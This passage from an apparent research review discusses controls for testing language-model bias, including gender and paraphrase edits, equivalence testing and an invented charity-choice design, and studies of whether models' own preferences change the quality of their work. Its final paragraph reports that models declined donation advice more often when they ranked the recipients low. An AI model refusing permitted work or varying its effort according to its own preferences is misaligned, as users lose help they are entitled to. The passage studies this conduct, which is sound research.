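The choice of control changed the result considerably. Fourteen of the 24 combinations differed significantly from repeated samples of the unchanged prompt, including two for the gender swap in the larger model. Twelve of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrases, though part of that drop may come from differences between the two tests. When the control was a fixed added sentence, both style edits had clear effects and the gender edits mostly didn't. But the style edits typically changed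 more than half of the tokens, so adding a single sentence was too small a change to be a good control for them.

Another weakness of the original finding is its measure of stability, mutual information, which measures how well the answer before an edit predicts the answer after it. A model that says "yes" to 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer scores only 0.08 bits, because its answers barely vary. A group of people who say "yes" to half the patients, then change 10% of their yeses and 10% of their noes, scores 0.53 bits and so would count as more stable. In the original study, the models recommended resources for nearly every patient and home care for almost none, so this could explain some of the gap between them and the students.

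The reanalysis didn't test any people, so it doesn't refute the comparison with them. A model could react to a change of gender no more than to any other edit and still be less consistent than a doctor. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used physicians as the baseline instead. It kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the edit. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' rose by 0.8.

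The physicians' answers were steady partly because the researchers dropped the cases where the majority answer changed. The result still matters to patients, who get different advice whatever feature of the text caused it. But it doesn't show whether the model discriminates by gender, because it doesn't separate the effect of gender from that of wording.

### A clear gender effect on occupations

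Some effects remain after controlling for paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They then swapped the genders and compared the results with those from matched paraphrases.

This time they also measured direction. Let d be +1 when the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 when it turns a woman into a man. Let Δ be the log-odds of "professor" after the swap, minus the log-odds after the control edit. They fitted

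Δ = β × d + error

A negative β means the model is less likely to answer "professor" when the person is a woman. In both models, β was about −0.5 and highly statistically significant.

This effect barely showed in the flip rate. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A log-odds shift of 0.5 would take a model from 50% to about 38% on an evenly balanced case, but very few cases were balanced. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift that small seldom changed the answer.

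Gender may matter more to a guess about someone's job than to a decision about a blood test. But the biography test was also about 45 times as large. Its excess JSD in the larger model was 0.005. In the medical test, the gender swap had an excess of 0.006 for the 70B model's decisions about resources, which wasn't significant with 100 patients. So the medical test could have missed an effect as large as the one on occupations.

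### What a failure to beat the control means

An edit may have an effect even if its results don't differ significantly from its control's. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no effect but never for it. For the smaller model on the exam questions, the gap between the gender edit and the rewording was 0.8 points. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, if the usual bell-curve approximation holds, so the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −1.8 to +3.4 points.

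To argue that an effect is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends. The tester first decides how large a difference would matter, say two percentage points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger, a check the exam result would fail.

A second reason for caution is that the control may not be harmless. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the patient's arm pain goes from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". Like the gender swap, this edit changes only one word, but the severity of pain is relevant to whether someone needs a doctor. If rewordings carry medical information, they change the answers for good reasons, and a gender effect has to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and read their null results as "indistinguishable from rewording", not as "no effect".

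A test that measures the size of a change but not its direction can also miss a consistent bias. They re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move an even decision to 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes stood out from its paraphrase control. Suppose a rewording raises the log-odds by 1 in half of the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the rest, while the change of race raises them by 1 every time. If the original decisions were evenly balanced, both edits would have the same average JSD, even though only the change of race would favour a group.

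For DiscrimEval, Yang and colleagues tested only the size of the changes, not their direction, so the changes could still lean consistently one way. A test of direction would also need a control, because the effects of harmless rewordings don't always average out to zero. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2, all 28 sets of matched paraphrases shifted the average probability of refusing treatment, at least before correction for multiple tests.

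### Adapting the method to a value question

These experiments test a model's sensitivity rather than its preferences. A diagnosis that changes with the patient's gender doesn't show that the model prefers men or women. To study a preference, the tester needs a question whose answers can be ranked by how much they favour a group.

The following design is an illustration, with invented numbers. A charity can fund either a clinic that will save ten older people or the restoration of a historic bridge. The tester prepares 100 such questions. Half of them name older people as the beneficiaries and half name younger people. Each question has three versions:

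- the original
- one that swaps the beneficiary, "older" for "younger" or the reverse
- one that makes an equally long neutral edit, such as "rescue" for "save"

The tester gives the model every version with the options in both orders and averages the two results. The table shows how often the model funds the clinic.

| Original beneficiaries | Original | Beneficiary swapped | Neutral edit |
|---|---|---|---|
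| Older people | 60% | 74% | 64% |
| Younger people | 75% | 63% | 78% |

Support for the clinic rises by 14 points when the beneficiaries become younger and falls by 12 when they become older, an average effect of 13 points in favour of the young. The neutral edit raises support by 4 points in the first row and 3 in the second. Scored the same way, these changes count as +4 and −3, an average of 0.5. The beneficiary effect exceeds the control by 12.5 points. If that difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, its standard error is 3, so the difference is about four standard errors above zero.

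Swapping in both directions removes the general effect of the new wording. A tester who used only the first row would have attributed all 14 points to the beneficiaries, even though a trivial edit could produce 4 of them.

The tester should check that the neutral edits really are neutral. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two judges review each paraphrase, and they could reject it for altering the task's meaning or constraints, for unnatural English, or for changing too little. The paper found no reliable shift in the average choices of four models across 262 accepted pairs. Individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions, so the tester should compare them question by question.

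The edit shouldn't change who tells the story, either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the point of view reversed 21% to 27% of moral verdicts, compared with 9% to 12% for edits that pushed the model toward a verdict. The language and system prompt also have to stay the same, since either can change a model's choices.

The control also needs as many versions as the test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used pairs of paraphrases but sets of three demographic variants. With only two possible verdicts, three interchangeable versions will get differing verdicts 1.5 times as often as two, even if demographics have no effect. A 10% flip rate for the paraphrase pairs would therefore correspond to 15% for the demographic sets.

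When a hosted model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can count replies, as in the table. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) offers a similar method for free text, which tests whether replies sampled before and after an edit differ in meaning more than they would by chance.

Even a clear result wouldn't show why the model favours the young. It might value younger people more, or it might count the years of life each rescue saves. Stating the same number of remaining years in every version would help separate these explanations. The tester would then need new controls, because the added text could change the answers. Nostalgebraist's rewording of the choices between lives shrank GPT-4o's exchange rates, but it had no control of this kind.

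### Whether preferred outcomes make models work harder

Control prompts can also help show whether a preference affects anything beyond the choice that revealed it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* first used forced choices to rank outcomes for each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. The paper then tested whether the models wrote better when more was at stake according to their own rankings.

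Each model wrote an entry for an imaginary competition, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation of a Chinese passage. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcome.

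The researchers also used the same tasks and judges to run comparisons that didn't depend on the model's ranking. In two of them, the promised outcome was always funding for care at a children's hospital. The table gives the share of contests, excluding ties, that the first-named version won.

| Comparison | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
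| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome against the children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The plea for effort had a significant effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the preferred outcomes had no significant effect in any of them. Larger gaps in the ranking didn't reliably lead to larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

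This null result is more informative than the medical one because the interval is narrow and the researchers showed that the judges could detect better work. The upper limit of 53.6% is only 3.6 points above an even split, compared with 26.8 points for the plea. More than half of the 8,400 contests between preferred and dispreferred outcomes were ties, so counting ties as half a win would bring the overall figure closer to 50%. The plea also raised quality above that of responses to the ordinary hospital prompt, which shows that the models had room to improve.

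The controls don't settle why the incentive failed. The plea is an instruction, so its effect shows that models follow instructions, not that any incentive could have worked. The harmful outcomes are better evidence that an incentive could work, because they changed the quality of the writing without any instruction about effort. But the researchers picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, and compared them with a prompt that had no sponsor. A model might also prefer one outcome without connecting it to the quality of an essay. The result is evidence against the idea that these rankings motivate better writing, but they may still affect other behaviour.

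Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences sometimes predict their behavior. They ranked 72 possible donation recipients by each of five models' preferences, then had the models advise a user on which of two recipients to support. The advice followed the rankings closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is partly expected, because asking a model for a recommendation is close to asking for its preference again.

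In a further test, the prompt said that a user would donate prize money from a competition to a named recipient if the model answered reading questions correctly. One control left out the competition, and another said that the user needed the money to support a family. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point, and a third tended to be less accurate. Preferences had a clearer effect on refusals. When the researchers removed the wording that discouraged refusals, all five models declined to give donation advice more often when they ranked the recipients low.
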